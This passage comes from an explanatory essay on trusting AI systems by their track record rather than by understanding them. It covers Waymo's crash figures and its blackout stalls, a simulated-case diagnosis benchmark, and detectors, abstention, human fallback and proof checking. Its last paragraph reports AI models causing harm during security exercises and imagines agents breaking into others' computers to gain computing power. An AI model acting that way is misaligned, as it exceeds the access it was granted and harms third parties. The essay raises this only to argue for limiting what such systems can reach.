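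This reply succeeds, but it relies on some understanding of the system. A proof that order can't matter is itself knowledge, however limited, of how the network computes its answers. The microscope's reliability likewise depends partly on the laws of optics, and a weather simulation's on the equations its programmers wrote down. When reliability extends beyond the tested cases, somebody usually understands something about why. Shen grants that interpretability can reduce the data needed and help when people have not fully specified a contract. The remaining disagreement is about how much understanding a particular use needs, which depends on how much of its range people can test.

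### Driverless taxis

Few AI systems have a longer public record than Alphabet's Waymo taxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

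| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes for Waymo over the whole distance, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The injury comparison corrects for human crashes that are never reported to the police, but the comparison of serious crashes does not, which if anything understates the crash rate of human drivers.

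By the reliabilist's standard, this is excellent evidence, and nobody needed to understand the cars' neural networks to collect it. But it covers only some driving conditions, since the human figures leave out freeways and none of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The record is also too short for a firm comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the same distance.

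On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, although a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The Voice SF reports that they managed well early in the blackout, but that requests for confirmation increasingly overloaded the system as evening came.

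KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in the road for two minutes or longer while waiting for a response, and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold trying to reach the company. Waymo's crews and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo suspended its service until the worst of the emergency had passed.

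None of this appears in the crash figures, because a car that stops in a junction may block a fire engine without hitting anything. Waymo had not prepared for so many cars meeting dark traffic lights at once, though the lights themselves were not really unfamiliar, since the cars crossed thousands of them. A rate per mile is a good summary when failures happen separately, but these had a common cause and happened together. 1,500 human drivers would have been very unlikely to stop at the same time to phone the same office. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Such a jam is hard to clear if remote workers treat each car as a separate problem.

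Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. If so, a perfect explanation of the cars' neural networks would have done little to prevent it. A simulated blackout with a realistic number of remote workers might have revealed the problem, which supports Shen's emphasis on testing, but only if someone had thought to run that test. Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the queue, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without a human check.

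### Diagnosis in simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis in steps. It simulates a panel of medical experts, and a coordinating program decides what the panel should do next. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system first asks about the patient's history and physical examination. It then orders tests, followed by more if the results call for them, and revises its working theory as it goes.

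Its hardest test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the set-up described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), another language model holds the facts of the case and reveals them only when the doctor or AI system asks the right question or orders the right test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

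The physicians' scores depended heavily on the test conditions. Without references, they did about a quarter as well as the system, and with references they did nearly half as well. Each worked alone, and there is no result for a team of specialists, which is what a hospital would assign to a baffling case.

A journal also chooses its cases because they are instructive, and each has a known answer. In a clinic, most patients with a puzzling symptom have something common, and some have nothing wrong with them. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with a certain symptom has a rare disease. A system recognises it in 83% of those who have it and wrongly suggests it for 5% of the others. Among 100,000 such patients, it would suggest the disease correctly for 83 and wrongly for 4,995, so fewer than 2% of those suggestions would be correct. The 5% is invented for illustration, but nobody can measure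 the real figure from a collection in which every patient has an unusual illness. The emergency cases are better evidence on this point because they are closer to ordinary practice.

Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave before their test results come back. The simulation also ended with a diagnosis, so it could not show whether anyone would have recovered sooner. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. EconoTimes does not give a starting date. Such a study would broaden the evidence far more than testing the system on another thousand cases from the journal.

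### Limits, detectors and abstention

If evidence covers only some situations, people can try to use the system only in those. The simplest way is to limit where it is used, or on whom. Waymo limits its taxis to certain cities, and European regulators cleared the commercial X-ray tool only for patients aged 14 and over. Such limits work well when they are easy to check, as a patient's age usually is. They don't prevent conditions from changing within the limits, such as when a city loses power or patients catch a new virus.

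Another safeguard is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. The simplest kind uses the network's own confidence and raises an alarm when its highest probability is low. This fails when a network is confidently wrong, as the radiology model was about the apple-shaped object. A second kind measures how far an input's internal activity is from what is normal. If h is the network's activity on a new image, μ the average activity on the training images, and Σ a table of how the parts of that activity vary together, the distance is

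D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

If h were a single number, D would be the number of standard deviations between h and the average. The detector flags any image whose D is above a cut-off.

Every cut-off produces two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a hospital X-rays 10,000 patients, of whom 10 are infants, and its detector flags 95% of infants' X-rays and 5% of everyone else's. It will flag nine or ten infants and about 500 other patients. Nearly all the alarms will be false, but a radiologist can read the roughly 510 flagged images, and the tool can handle the rest. A higher cut-off would save the radiologist time but leave more infants' X-rays to the tool.

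The benefit can be large even if nobody knows how the tool works. Let u be the share of unfamiliar cases, d the share of those that the detector catches, f the tool's failure rate on the ones it misses, and h the radiologist's failure rate on the ones it catches. The rate of failures on unfamiliar cases, as a share of all patients, is

u[(1 − d)f + dh].

If u is 0.1%, d is 95% and h is 2%, then in the worst case, where the tool fails on every infant the detector misses, there are about 7 failures per 100,000 patients. There would be 100 if the tool read every infant's X-ray and always got it wrong. The hospital gets this protection without learning anything about f, which is probably the best argument for safeguards as a substitute for understanding.

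Everything now depends on d, but the hospital can measure d only for kinds of unfamiliar input that it has examples of. A detector that catches images of infants may pass images from a new type of scanner. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar failure in 2018. They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a new picture was, and the models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than the kind they had learned from. Zhen Fang and colleagues later proved that, in some circumstances, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. Detectors work when their designers make correct assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs will be like, so they reduce the problem but don't remove it.

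A system can also abstain when it is unsure. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs L and passing the case to a person costs A. If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so it should answer only if

p > 1 − A/L.

When a mistake is a hundred times as bad as using a radiologist's time, the system should answer only if its stated probability of being correct is above 99%. But this rule depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which may be accurate on familiar data and misleading on other data, such as the retinal photographs from a new type of camera.

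### When people take over

Detectors and abstention both pass difficult cases to someone else, so they work only if that person is available and the system can safely wait. An X-ray can usually wait ten minutes with little harm, but stopping a car in a junction to wait for advice is itself a decision that may be unsafe.

The San Francisco blackout showed how quickly requests for human help can exceed what remote operators can handle. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If, hypothetically, each operator could settle one request a minute, they could keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 100 the queue would grow by 30 a minute. After an hour it would contain 1,800 requests, and a new one would wait about 26 minutes. A human fallback can seem more than adequate on ordinary days and then fail within an hour, because the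 event that makes the cases difficult also makes them arrive together. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires driverless-car companies to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds.

The person also has to notice that something is wrong. Shen cites Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, killing nine people. One of its altimeters had failed, but the pilots kept relying on the autopilot, even though they were trained and able to take control. A supervisor who has watched a system perform correctly a thousand times has little reason to look closely the next time, so a good record can weaken the safeguard meant to catch rare failures. Shen recommends that developers try to match people's trust to a system's actual abilities instead of increasing it.

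### Outputs that anyone can check

For some tasks, people can avoid the problem by checking each answer. With the two programs for sorting exam marks, anyone can confirm that a list is in order by comparing each mark with the next, and that it contains the same marks as before. The program with no tally for a bonus mark of 104 would fail this check. The check works whichever algorithm produced the list and whether or not the input was familiar. The user needs to trust only the check, which is much simpler than the program.

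People can trust a mathematical proof without understanding how it was found, provided the proof can be checked. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that a fluid obeying them can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). No one can state the algorithm they used, and the problem was very unfamiliar, since mathematicians had failed to solve it for generations. People can still be confident that the theorem is true, because a computer has checked the proof.

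A proof checker is an ordinary program that people wrote and can read. It takes a statement in a formal language and a proof broken into small steps, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician or a machine trying to deceive, so trust in the result depends on the checker, the rules and the formal statement.

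People still have to be careful with the statement. The checker confirms exactly the formula as written, and a reader who missed the words "outside force" would think that OpenAI had proved more than it had. A theorem about a fluid with no outside force would need its own proof. Outside mathematics, people can rarely state what they want so exactly.

For many useful outputs, a test can confirm one answer but not its opposite. If MAI-DxO suggests a rare infection, a laboratory test may confirm it, and the doctor doesn't need to know how the system reached the diagnosis. But no single test can confirm a finding that nothing is seriously wrong. Similarly, running a computer program can reveal a fault but seldom proves that there are none.

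Checking the output also doesn't show what a system did while producing it. A correct proof could come from agents that had broken into someone else's computers to get more processing power. Anthropic's models caused harm while completing their security exercises, and inspecting only the secret data they retrieved would not have revealed it. Developers who want to rely on checked answers from a system they don't understand therefore still have to limit what it can access while it works.
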